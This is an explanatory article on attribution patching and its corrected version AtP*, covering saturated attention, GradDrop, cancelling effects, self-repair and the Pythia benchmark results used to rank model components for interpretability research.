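In Nanda's notebook, by contrast, the estimates for queries and keys were good on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two tests differed in model, task, metric and direction of patching, and no experiment shows which difference was responsible. Both results are compatible with Nanda's reasoning in the post, where he expected poor estimates only if a crucial attention weight started very close to 0 or 1. He also noted that softmax becomes a sigmoid in one attention score when the others are fixed.

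The blog post had already warned informally about saturation, but it proposed no fix, and its experiments did not indicate that queries and keys needed one. Kramár and colleagues turned the warning into a condition on the clean and corrupted inputs, found important nodes that AtP had missed, and supplied a fix that took little enough compute to run on every query and key.

### What the fix leaves linear

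Everything after the softmax is still estimated linearly. This introduces no error at the next step, because a head's output is exactly linear in its attention weights when the values are fixed. But the output then passes through layer normalisation, MLP layers and later attention softmaxes, which are all nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that this later part of the network causes most of AtP's error.

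A related technique from Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, gives some idea of how much error can remain. It also computes the change in attention exactly and uses a fixed gradient for the rest of the model. They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that encodes each token's position by rotating its queries and keys. They rotated selected keys as if their tokens had moved by 16 or 128 positions, then compared the predicted change in the answer with the actual change when they ran the altered model.

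Across 92,160 such edits, the predictions had the right sign about 95% to 97% of the time. Their average error was 74% to 83% lower than that of a fully linear estimate. But the fully linear estimate did worse than predicting no change, and the improved predictions had only 36% to 51% less error than that baseline. The attention step was exact, so the remaining error came from treating later layers as linear. The experiment shows that an exact softmax can remove most of the error and still leave a lot, but it doesn't directly test the QK fix, because the fully linear estimate also approximated the rotation and some of the shifts were deliberately large.

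Huang and colleagues also point out that the QK fix keeps the values fixed. This is correct for patching a key alone, but adding a key's estimate to a value's estimate can mispredict the effect of patching both. Suppose the weight on a position falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its value rises from 1 to 3, and all other values are 0. The head's output falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a change of −0.6. Changing the key alone gives −0.8, and changing the value alone gives +1.8, so their sum is +1.0. The sum has the wrong sign because the value's estimate still uses the old weight of 0.9. The missing interaction term is the change in weight times the change in value, −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. In six tests on two Qwen models, including this term reduced the average error by 89% to 99.6%.

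The QK fix is also limited to the queries and keys themselves. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 matters only because it changes a query in layer 9. Its AtP estimate still depends on an ordinary backward pass through the softmax in layer 9, so a saturated attention weight there can hide the neuron's effect. Methods based on integrated gradients, such as *EAP-GP* (2025), address saturation more generally by collecting gradients at several points between the two prompts, which takes more backward passes.

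### Why neurons are patched after their activation function

Neurons also have a saturation problem, but a simple choice avoids most of it. A neuron's pre-activation is the input to its activation function. In GPT-2 and Pythia, that function is GELU, which is almost flat for strongly negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −4 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted prompt. GELU gives about 0 for the first and 1.95 for the second. Its slope at −4 is about −0.0005, so an estimate based on the pre-activation predicts a change of 6 × −0.0005 = −0.003 in the neuron's output. The true change is 1.95, so the estimate is hundreds of times too small and has the wrong sign.

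Kramár and colleagues therefore define a neuron node as the value after the activation function. The saved activations from the two runs already contain the exact outputs, so AtP uses their difference of 1.95 directly. The next operation, a matrix multiplication, is linear. The choice doesn't affect activation patching, because replacing the input to GELU has the same effect as replacing its output with the matching value.

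Queries and keys have no equally simple alternative, because each attention weight depends on both a query and a whole set of keys. The QK fix has to compute attention weights that appear in neither the clean nor the corrupted run, using either a corrupted query with clean keys or a clean query with one key corrupted.

Results in *When Attribution Patching Lies* support the choice for neurons. The study added a second-order correction, which accounts for how the metric curves around the starting point. The correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for those patched after it. This difference is consistent with the activation function contributing most of the curvature that the correction can capture.

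The same problem arises when estimating how an earlier component affects a particular neuron, because the estimate has to pass through the neuron's activation function. Kramár and colleagues propose a fix based on the same principle as the QK fix. It estimates the change in the neuron's pre-activation linearly, applies the activation function exactly, and uses the gradient only from there on.

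## Why does attribution patching miss components whose effects nearly cancel?

Attribution patching can miss an important component even when each part of its calculation is only slightly wrong. A node's direct effect reaches the logits through the residual stream without passing through any later layer. Its indirect effect passes through later layers, whose outputs change because the stream they read has changed. Activation patching measures the total effect, which is roughly the sum of the two.

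If a node's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating one can remove most of the estimated total. Suppose patching a node raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The node may then rank too low for a researcher to check it.

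The damage depends on how much of the effect cancels:

relative error of the total = relative error of the indirect effect × |indirect effect| / |total effect|

In the example this is 10% × 0.90 / 0.10 = 90%.

Kramár and colleagues treat this failure as unrelated to saturation, because it can happen without any function being flat. They expect the error to come from the indirect effect, which passes through softmaxes and neurons before reaching the output. An error in the other direction does little harm, because it only makes the node rank higher than it should. For example, if the gradient estimate of the indirect effect were −0.81, the estimated total would be 0.19.

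### How GradDrop works

GradDrop, the second correction in AtP*, blocks one layer at a time so that opposing effects no longer cancel:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run a backward pass on the clean run, but set the gradient on the output of layer ℓ to zero. Nothing then flows back through that layer, although the gradient still flows past it along the residual stream.
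3. For each node, multiply the change in activation by this modified gradient and take the absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the model's L layers.
5. Add up each node's L results and divide by L − 1.

As a formula:

GradDrop estimate = (1 / (L − 1)) × sum over layers ℓ of |AtP estimate with layer ℓ dropped|

When the dropped layer is the node's own, no gradient reaches the node, so that term is zero. The direct effect appears in only L − 1 of the L terms, so the method divides the sum by L − 1 instead of L to keep the direct effect at its proper size.

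Suppose the model in the example has ten layers, and only one of them carries the indirect effect. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight leaves the estimate at 0.01:

(1.00 + 8 × 0.01 + 0) / 9 = 0.12

This is twelve times the AtP estimate and happens to be close to the true effect of 0.10. Only one term in the average avoids the cancellation, so it contributes less as the model gets deeper. With 40 layers, the same node would score (1.00 + 38 × 0.01) / 39 = 0.035.

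GradDrop also raises the scores of nodes whose effects really do cancel. If the indirect effect were exactly −1.00 and the gradient estimated it accurately, AtP would correctly give 0, but GradDrop would give a false positive of 1.00 / 9 = 0.11 in the ten-layer model.

GradDrop's L backward passes all start from the same clean forward pass and add to the compute for AtP. Reusing intermediate results reduces them to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes, or 6.5 for a 12-layer model. For example, dropping layer 8 doesn't change the backward pass until it reaches layer 8, so only the layers below need new gradients. GradDrop can easily be combined with the QK fix, because the exact changes in attention weights stay the same and only the gradients on those weights need recomputing. GradDrop still requires noticeable extra compute upfront, which is worthwhile only if it finds nodes that AtP would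 have missed.

Nanda's blog post had already described the basic operation in GradDrop. Overwriting a layer's output with its own saved value leaves the model's output unchanged but stops gradients from flowing back through that layer. Nanda suggested using this to study one MLP layer's effect through every route except those through the next layer. GradDrop repeats this for every layer and combines the results into a score.

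### The argument for dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for GradDrop's estimate. It shouldn't be much smaller than AtP's, since that could create new false negatives. It usually shouldn't be much larger either, because verifying false positives takes compute. But it should be much larger when cancellation makes AtP's estimate small.

To check for components whose effects nearly cancel, AtP* splits the gradient into paths. Each path from a node to the output passes through some of the later layers and skips the rest along the residual stream. With three later layers there are 2³ = 8 paths, and the one that skips all three gives the direct effect. The full gradient is the sum of the gradients along these paths. Dropping a layer deletes every path that passes through it and leaves the others unchanged.

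Let k be the number of later layers that matter for a node's effect. Dropping any layer that doesn't matter leaves the AtP estimate as it was, which proves a lower limit:

GradDrop estimate ≥ (L − k − 1)/(L − 1) × |AtP estimate|

With ten layers and k = 1, GradDrop keeps at least eight ninths of the AtP estimate, so the first requirement holds if k is small. That k is small is an empirical claim, which Kramár and colleagues support by citing earlier work on residual networks. If all nine other layers mattered, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

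The second requirement has a proved upper limit:

GradDrop estimate ≤ (L − k − 1)/(L − 1) × |AtP estimate| + k/(L − 1) × (sum of the sizes of all path estimates)

In the ten-layer example, GradDrop can triple the estimate only if the sizes of the path estimates add up to at least 19 times the size of their total. Kramár and colleagues consider that much cancellation possible but generally unlikely. Their reasoning is weaker for nodes that depend on many layers. If k were 9, the limit would allow a tripling once the sizes added up to 3 times the size of the total.

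For the third requirement, the AtP* paper starts with a node that has a large direct effect but a tiny AtP estimate. The effects along its indirect paths must therefore add up to almost exactly cancel the direct effect. Each of those paths passes through at least one later layer, so dropping each layer in turn removes every path at least once. The paper proves that if each path passes through only one later layer, the resulting changes add up to at least the size of the whole indirect effect. In the example, a direct effect more than 3 times the AtP estimate is enough to guarantee an improvement, and the actual direct effect is 100 times the estimate.

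Paths through several layers are not covered by that proof. The changes could then be much smaller than the indirect effect, which Kramár and colleagues call "possible but intuitively unlikely". A case where it happens is easy to construct. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and two later layers, A and B, can each cancel it:

| Path | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 |
| Through A only | −0.99 |
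| Through B only | −0.99 |
| Through A, then B | +0.99 |
| Total | 0.01 |

The last path is positive because B has almost nothing left to cancel once A has acted. Dropping A or B alone leaves 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, so GradDrop's estimate is 0.01, no better than AtP's. Models may well contain overlapping backups like this, since several heads compensate for the same loss in IOI.

GradDrop also can't separate effects that cancel inside one layer. Edin and colleagues describe two positions that each have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry identical values. Raising one score shifts weight between them without changing the head's output, so the gradient on each score is zero. Lowering both scores together would change the output, but activation patching a single score also shows no effect, so this isn't a false negative by AtP's standard.

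Kramár and colleagues ultimately rest their case on experiments, in which GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### Three neurons in Pythia-12B

The most direct evidence for cancellation comes from neurons on the prompt pair that asks which country Barcelona or Beijing is in. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives among them. For three of these neurons, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect to get the direct-effect ratio. In the worked example, this ratio is 10 (1.00 / 0.10).

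The three ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect.

If the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, the ratio of direct to total effect can exceed 1 only when the two oppose each other. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect must be about 11 or 13 times the size of the total, depending on the signs, so an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect effect would be enough to bring the estimate to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, it would take an error of between 16% and 23%. Both neurons fit the cancellation explanation well.

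Cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain the neuron with a ratio of 0, because that neuron has no direct effect. Neurons before the last token position normally have none, since information can only move between positions through attention. But two indirect paths can still cancel each other. If one contributes 1.00 through one layer and another contributes −0.99 through a different layer, AtP gives 0.01. In a ten-layer model, GradDrop gives (0.99 + 1.00 + 7 × 0.01) / 9 = 0.23.

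The upper limit in the path argument supports this reading. GradDrop can raise an estimate a lot only if the estimated paths largely cancel. If the neuron's rank improved because its estimate rose, its estimated indirect paths must have opposed each other. The true effects along those paths remain uncertain. Measuring them would take a further experiment, such as patching the neuron while holding one later layer at a time at its clean output. "Cancellation between paths" is therefore a better description of the failure, and cancellation between direct and indirect paths is one case of it.

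Three neurons on one prompt pair also can't show how often a high ratio leads to a false negative. They were chosen because GradDrop helped them, and there is no matching figure for high-ratio neurons that AtP had ranked correctly.

### Cancellation across prompts

Effects can also cancel between prompt pairs, which is a separate problem. Suppose patching a node raises the loss by 0.6 on one pair and lowers it by 0.5 on another. The average effect is 0.05, although the average size of the effect is 0.55. Small errors in the estimates for the two pairs could easily make their average zero.

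Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging. GradDrop plays no part in that step. They measure this kind of cancellation as:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of the sizes of the effects)

A ratio of 0 means all the effects have the same sign, and 1 means they cancel completely. In the example, the ratio is 1 − 0.1/1.1 = 0.91. The AtP* paper found frequent cancellation across its 120 IOI prompt pairs, but it did not test how many false negatives its averaging method prevents.

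The AtP* paper defines the true effect over many prompts inconsistently. Its formal definition averages the signed effects and then takes the absolute value, which gives 0.05 in the example. An appendix describes averaging the absolute values instead, which gives 0.55. The paper names the formal definition as its evaluation target, so "true effect" here means the absolute value of the average effect. A node whose effects have mixed signs can therefore have a large AtP estimate and a small true effect, even if the estimate for every pair is perfect.

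Using many prompts also makes GradDrop less useful. Whether paths nearly cancel depends heavily on the prompt pair, so a node that AtP misses on one pair may get a reasonable estimate on others.

### Self-repair and the backup heads

Opposing paths could be common in language models because of self-repair, in which later components make up for damage to an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with values from other prompts and measured how each later layer's direct effect changed.

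In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top answer than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. Around the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, as an explanation for backup heads in GPT-2 small. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

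In these cases, the damage is the direct effect and the repair is an indirect effect of the opposite sign. A 70% repair usually isn't enough to hide a node. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.70, a 10% error in the indirect effect changes the estimated total from 0.30 to 0.23 or 0.37. A serious false negative requires a more complete repair or a larger error.

Layers can also oppose each other in an undamaged model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2 or Phi. This makes opposing paths more plausible in general, but they compared the directions of whole layer outputs, which doesn't show how much a particular neuron's effects on the metric cancel.

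Nanda had expected the opposite error for the backup heads, whose sharply curved responses should lead a linear estimate to flag them as important. The shape of the later layer's response determines which error occurs. In each row below, the direct effect is 1.00 and the true indirect effect is −0.90:

| Response of the later layer | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
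| Proportional to the change | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slightly too steep at the starting point | −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Flat at the starting point, then switches on | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The last row produces the kind of overestimate Nanda described, and the middle row produces the false negative Kramár and colleagues found. Strong curvature can therefore make attribution patching flag a node whose effect the model mostly cancels, while mild curvature can make it miss one. Nanda's observation about backup heads holds for one case, but attribution patching can still fail in other cases where effects cancel.

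Later papers disagree about which shape is typical. Rushing and Nanda concluded in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that it does have a single mechanism, in which later components already oppose the earlier one in the intact model and damaging the earlier one reduces that opposition. They changed the strength of an earlier signal in steps and measured how the later components responded. The response was approximately linear for 68 of 81 later components in four models that judged whether statements were true, and for seven of the ten IOI heads that they could test in GPT-2 small.

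A nearly straight response is evidence for the first two rows of the table over the third, and against strong curvature as the usual pattern. False negatives are still a risk, because the straight lines predicted intermediate responses with a median error of 9% of each component's range, and errors of about that size can matter when effects nearly cancel.

Some components may still become active only after others are damaged. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for these dormant backups by removing a main set of components and measuring which others become more important. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a mix of two responses in Pythia-410M, the smallest model in the AtP* tests. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup response grew, and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

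Self-repair also raises a question about using activation patching as the standard, because a component that is mainly responsible for a behavior in the intact model can still have a small total effect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that such components could count as further false negatives, which their tests don't measure. GradDrop may give these components higher scores, because one of its terms leaves out the layer that does the repair. But a researcher who then verifies them with activation patching will see only their small total effects and may discard them.

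## How was AtP* tested, and how much did it improve?

The false negatives that illustrate the QK fix and GradDrop came from one prompt pair in one model. To test how widely the corrections help, Kramár and colleagues compared AtP, its corrected versions and four gradient-free methods on four model sizes and five sets of prompts. AtP beat all four alternatives. The corrections improved it further in some settings, but the paper recommends full AtP* only for single prompt pairs.

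### Models and nodes

All four models belong to Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained every size on the same text in the same order, which makes the sizes easier to compare.

The tests treat attention nodes (queries, keys, values and head outputs) and neuron nodes separately, because a typical neuron is likely to have a different size of effect from a typical head. Even on short prompts there are many of both:

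| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Stream width | Attention nodes, 15-token prompt | Neuron nodes, 7-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 23,040 | 688,128 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 7,680 | 917,504 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 61,440 | 2,293,760 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 86,400 | 5,160,960 |

For Pythia-12B, the attention count is 36 layers × 40 heads × 4 vectors × 15 tokens. Each MLP has 20,480 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream, so the neuron count is 36 layers × 20,480 neurons × 7 tokens.

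The table uses the lengths of the paper's IOI and city–country prompts. A brute-force sweep takes one forward pass per node, but some of those passes are unnecessary. The first three tokens of the city–country prompt are the same in the clean and corrupted versions, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so patching a node at those positions changes nothing. Skipping them still leaves about 2.9 million neuron nodes in Pythia-12B.

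### Prompts and metric

Kramár and colleagues expected a fairly clean circuit for two of the single prompt pairs. The city–country pair, with Barcelona and Beijing, tests factual recall, which earlier research had linked to early MLP layers and a few late attention heads. The compute comparison uses this pair for neurons. It uses IOI for attention nodes because IOI depends mainly on attention heads. The clean IOI prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the corrupted one replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley".

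In Nanda's post, the corrupted sentence had a single right answer. With this replacement, Ashley gives the drink, so both Michael and Jessica are plausible recipients. A logit difference needs one particular wrong answer to compare with, which is awkward here. The paper instead uses the negative log probability of the clean prompt's answer, "Jessica". This probably makes the test slightly harder for AtP, because a log probability, unlike a logit difference, isn't linear in the final logits.

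The third pair is random text from the Pile, the collection of English documents Pythia was trained on. The clean prompt is "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously", and the next word is "think". The corrupted prompt is an unrelated fragment about rules and regulations. The prompts share only the marker at the start, so a patch carries over much more than one detail. Kramár and colleagues included this pair because the other two might be cases where a linear estimate works best.

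The remaining two settings average over many prompt pairs, which the paper calls distributions:

- The IOI distribution uses six names. Each pair needs two names for the clean prompt and a third for the corrupted one, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs. This setting tests attention nodes.
- The "a/an" distribution asks the model to pick up an object. The clean prompt names one of ten objects that take "a", such as a boat, and the corrupted prompt names one of ten that take "an", such as an apple. That gives 100 pairs, which test neurons. Each prompt starts with one solved example of each article, because the smaller models did poorly without them.

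Most of the experiments use single pairs. True effects are expensive to measure on a distribution, and a researcher doesn't always have one.

### Counting forward passes

Kramár and colleagues score a method by how few forward passes it takes to find and verify the K nodes with the largest true effects. The count includes the compute used to estimate the effects, plus one pass for each node the researcher then patches, working down from the largest estimate. They call this the cost of verified recall, where recall is the share of the K nodes that the search has found.

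Suppose a model has 10,000 nodes, ten of which matter. A quick estimate takes 4 forward passes and ranks nine of the ten correctly, but it puts the least important of the ten at rank 3,000. A thorough estimate takes 40 passes and ranks all ten correctly. An oracle is an imaginary method that starts with the correct order and only has to verify it.

| | Quick estimate | Thorough estimate | Oracle |
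|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to make the estimates | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Passes to find the top node | 5 | 41 | 1 |
| Passes to find nine of the ten | 13 | 49 | 9 |
| Passes to find all ten | 3,004 | 50 | 10 |
| Summary score | 3.4 | 17 | 1 |

One false negative increases the number of passes the quick estimate needs from 13 to 3,004, while a false positive near the top of the list would add only one pass.

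The last row is the paper's single-number summary, the inverse-rank-weighted geometric mean. For each K, it divides the method's cost by the oracle's cost, which is K. It then averages these ratios on a logarithmic scale and gives each one a weight of 1/K:

relative cost = exp[ sum over K of (1/K) × log(cost of top K / K) ÷ sum over K of (1/K) ]

The weights make each order of magnitude of K count about equally. Without them, the results for K between 100 and 1,000 would far outweigh those for K between 1 and 10.

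The summary score can rank methods wrongly for someone who wants to find every important node. In the example, the thorough estimate finds all ten in a sixtieth of the passes, yet its score is five times worse because its 36 extra passes count heavily at the smallest values of K. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the score puts AtP* at a disadvantage whenever GradDrop finds nothing new, and direct readers to the full curves of passes needed for each K.

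Both measures rely on hindsight. Measuring the work needed to find all ten nodes assumes that the search stops at the tenth, but a researcher who has found nine can't tell that another is at rank 3,000.

### The methods AtP had to beat

The simplest alternative is iterative patching, which patches nodes one at a time, in random order for a single prompt pair. With 10,000 nodes, finding all ten nodes in a given set takes about 9,092 passes on average.

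The other three use fewer passes by patching many nodes at once. They assume that patching a group changes the metric by about the sum of the changes from patching each node separately, but backup heads violate this assumption.

Blocks shuffles the nodes into groups of a fixed size and patches each group in one run. It then patches individual nodes, starting with the members of the group that had the largest effect. Suppose the ten important nodes in the example are in ten different blocks:

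| Block size | Passes to patch every block | Passes to patch all members of ten blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 20 | 5,020 |
| 20 | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| 250 | 40 | 2,500 | 2,540 |

Small blocks take many passes to survey, while large blocks contain many unimportant nodes. The best size also depends on how many nodes the researcher wants to find. Finding just one takes at most 290 passes with blocks of 250 and at most 520 with blocks of 20.

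Hierarchical patching tries to avoid that choice by putting small blocks inside larger ones. It patches the large blocks, splits those with the largest effects, patches the pieces, and continues down to single nodes. Kramár and colleagues split each block into three. If only one of N nodes matters and each split makes B pieces, isolating it takes about:

B × log(N) / log(B)

For 10,000 nodes, this is about 25 passes with B = 3, 27 with B = 2 and 40 with B = 10. The formula is smallest at B = e (about 2.72), and 3 is the best whole number. Both grouping methods can miss a node if another member of its block has an opposite effect of similar size.

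Subsampling means patching random sets of nodes and estimating each node's effect by comparing the results for sets that contain it with the results for sets that don't. In the tests, each node had a 1% or 3% chance of being included in a set.

Kramár and colleagues tried a range of settings for Blocks, Hierarchical and subsampling, ran each setting with five random seeds, and kept the one with the lowest relative cost for each method. This favored the alternatives, since AtP and AtP* have no such settings to tune. Bad settings are therefore unlikely to explain why AtP did better. Subsampling is a possible exception, because inclusion probabilities above 3% had consistently done worse and the paper tried none below 1%.

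### Results on single prompt pairs

On the city–country and IOI pairs, AtP found the most important nodes with clearly fewer passes than any rival method, and AtP* did better than AtP at finding all of them. The grouping methods and subsampling improved on brute force. The paper plots these results on logarithmic scales and describes the speed-up only as a "significant improvement", without giving a number.

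The QK fix helped with attention nodes. It takes less compute than two forward passes, so it saves compute overall if it moves the last node a researcher needs up the ranking by two places. It has no effect on neuron nodes, where AtP* is just AtP with GradDrop.

GradDrop has to improve the ranking by more to be worth using. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop needs the equivalent of at least 18.5 backward passes, or 37 forward passes at two per backward pass. It therefore saves compute only if it moves the last missing node up by more than 37 places, which is a small improvement when the node would otherwise be thousands of places down. The number of passes depends on the model's depth and not on its parameter count, so Pythia-1B, with 16 layers, needs only about 17 forward passes, while the smaller but deeper Pythia-410M needs about 25.

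Whether GradDrop looks like an improvement therefore depends on the measure. AtP* looks worse than AtP with the QK fix alone in the summary scores for these two pairs, but the full curves for Pythia-12B show that GradDrop helps avoid false negatives. AtP* is the better method for a researcher who wants to miss as few important nodes as possible. Someone who wants a handful of top nodes quickly would do better without GradDrop.

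Kramár and colleagues also relaxed the target from all of the top K nodes to 90% of them. The resulting curves showed that AtP* missed only a small minority of nodes, though this means it still had false negatives after both corrections. The number of passes needed for full recall depends on whichever important node has the worst rank, so a method can look poor at 100% recall even if it ranks nearly every node well. In the example, one node accounted for 2,991 of the 3,004 passes.

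A later test on neurons in a newer model suggests that GradDrop often changes little. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used AtP and AtP* to choose which neurons to verify in Gemma-2-9B. Compared with AtP, AtP* reduced the remaining error by only about 1% or less and took longer. However, they measured the total error in effect sizes, which would barely change if GradDrop corrected the estimates for one or two neurons out of thousands.

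On the random text, AtP and AtP* were only somewhat less effective than on the two cleaner pairs. The ranking was still fairly accurate even though the prompts differed in nearly everything, whereas Nanda had relied on pairs that differ in one detail. This may be because a single neuron or head is a small part of the residual stream whatever the prompts are. Kramár and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a single pair.

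### Results on distributions

Verifying a node takes much more compute on a distribution than on a single prompt pair, because finding its average effect over 120 pairs takes 120 forward passes. AtP also has to run once per pair, but this takes only about as much compute as verifying four nodes. The paper divides all these compute figures by the number of pairs.

Subsampling benefits most from the change. Each of its runs can use a different prompt pair as well as a different set of nodes, so more pairs don't require more runs. For example, it can spread 12,000 runs over 120 pairs, with 100 runs on each, instead of using them all on one pair. Blocks and Hierarchical don't have this advantage, because they have to patch each group on every pair.

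Iterative patching also improves, because it can use earlier measurements to choose which nodes to verify. It alternates between sampling and verification. In the sampling phase, it patches every unverified node on one new prompt pair. It then ranks the nodes by the average size of their effects so far and verifies the top ones on the remaining pairs. With 12,000 nodes and 120 pairs, each sampling phase takes 12,000 passes. Kramár and colleagues verify 12,000 / 120 = 100 nodes at a time, which takes about 12,000 more passes, so the two phases get equal compute. The method finds large effects early if they appear on many pairs, but it can be slow to find a node that matters on only a few.

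AtP still did well against these stronger alternatives, especially with the QK fix on attention nodes. Adding GradDrop helped little, because averaging over many prompts already reduces the harm from cancellation. Averaging seems to reduce the errors from saturated attention less, perhaps because a head that attends almost entirely to one name will often do the same when the names change.

### Which version the paper recommends

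The recommendations follow these results:

| What the researcher wants to rank | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Attention nodes or neurons, one prompt pair | AtP* |
| Attention nodes, many prompt pairs | AtP with the QK fix |
| Neurons, many prompt pairs | AtP |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Ordinary activation patching |
| Whole layers at many positions, too many to patch, one pair | Blocks |
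| Whole layers at many positions, too many to patch, many pairs | Subsampling |

Plain AtP also suits other nodes that don't feed directly into a nonlinear function. Kramár and colleagues were less sure that a linear estimate would be good enough for the larger components, and there are usually few enough of these to patch directly. Blocks and subsampling are for cases where a long prompt makes direct patching too slow. For a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues suggest Blocks because its results are easy to interpret.

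How much checking to do depends on which errors matter. A researcher who must not miss a node should verify the top of the ranking and then run the paper's statistical check on the rest. One who can tolerate missed nodes can skip the statistical check, and one who can also tolerate false positives may not need to verify anything. This advice applies to settings like those tested, and Kramár and colleagues urge caution with other metrics, nodes or kinds of prompt.

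### Limits of the benchmark

The tests cover only three single prompt pairs and two narrow templates, which can't represent everything a language model does. The paper uses the city–country and random pairs partly because Pythia-410M already predicted them well. No test involves long reasoning or free-form answers.

All the models also come from one family, Pythia, whose design may affect the results. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia so that the attention and MLP halves of each layer run in parallel on the same input. In GPT-2, the MLP half runs after the attention half and receives its output. A signal can therefore pass through two nonlinear stages per layer in GPT-2 but only one in Pythia, so linear estimates might be more accurate for Pythia. Pythia also uses separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Nanda had suggested that sharing one matrix caused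 the poor estimates for GPT-2's first MLP layer, so the neuron results may not carry over to models that share one.

The benchmark scores only the ranking of nodes, not the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes, so a method that made every estimate ten times too small would still get a perfect score. Kramár and colleagues assumed that anyone who needed accurate sizes would verify the top nodes, which would also expose false positives. They didn't report how common false positives were. *When Attribution Patching Lies* later measured errors in effect size for ordinary attribution patching but didn't include AtP* in the comparison.

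The paper also doesn't check whether the top-ranked nodes match circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Its standard is activation patching, which has the advantage of not depending on anyone's interpretation of the circuit. But this leaves open whether AtP* would help someone reconstruct a circuit such as the one Wang and colleagues found for IOI.

Averaging over a distribution can also hide nodes that matter on only some prompts. Suppose a node responds only when the answer is "Sarah", as in 20 of the 120 IOI pairs, and patching it raises the loss by 1.2 on each of them. Its average effect across all 120 pairs is 0.2. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that responded to particular names in this way. Finding such nodes adds little to a method's benchmark score.

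A more serious gap is that the main results all concern noising. They don't directly support using AtP* for denoising, which is also common, and AtP* performed poorly at denoising on the IOI distribution for unexplained reasons. The choice of metric seems to matter less, since rankings under noising looked similar when the team switched to the logit difference or the log-odds of the right answer.

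Neurons may not be the best units to rank. The paper cites growing evidence that meaningful features correspond to directions across many neurons. Researchers extract such features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a layer's activity using a few active features. In one successful example, a layer of 500 neurons had only 10 to 20 features active at a time. Patching those features one by one takes far fewer runs than patching every neuron, so a fast estimate would be less necessary, although frontier models may need many more active features.

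These 2024 results come from models that are now old. The largest has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the prompts are at most a few dozen tokens long. This kind of benchmark requires measuring every true effect, which nobody can do for a long prompt in a model the size of Chinchilla, so it can test AtP* only on problems small enough to solve without it.

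## How can a user bound what AtP* has missed?

Verifying the K nodes with the largest AtP* estimates does not guarantee that the rest are unimportant. Kramár and colleagues therefore offer a statistical check that patches many nodes at once in random combinations. It lets a user make statements such as "with 99% confidence, no unverified node has a true effect above 0.1".

### Patching random sets of nodes

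The check uses subsampling, the benchmark method that patches random sets of nodes, with each node included with probability p. After many runs, the estimate for a node n is:

estimated effect of n = average change in runs that patched n − average change in runs that didn't

Take a made-up model with four nodes and p set to one half. Patching A alone raises the loss by 1.0, patching B alone raises it by 0.3, and C and D have no effect. Six runs might come out like this:

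| Run | Patched nodes | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1.3 |
| 2 | B, C | 0.3 |
| 3 | A, D | 1.0 |
| 4 | C | 0 |
| 5 | A, C | 1.0 |
| 6 | B, D | 0.3 |

These runs give an estimate for every node:

| Node | Average with the node | Average without it | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.87 | −0.43 | 0 |
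| D | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

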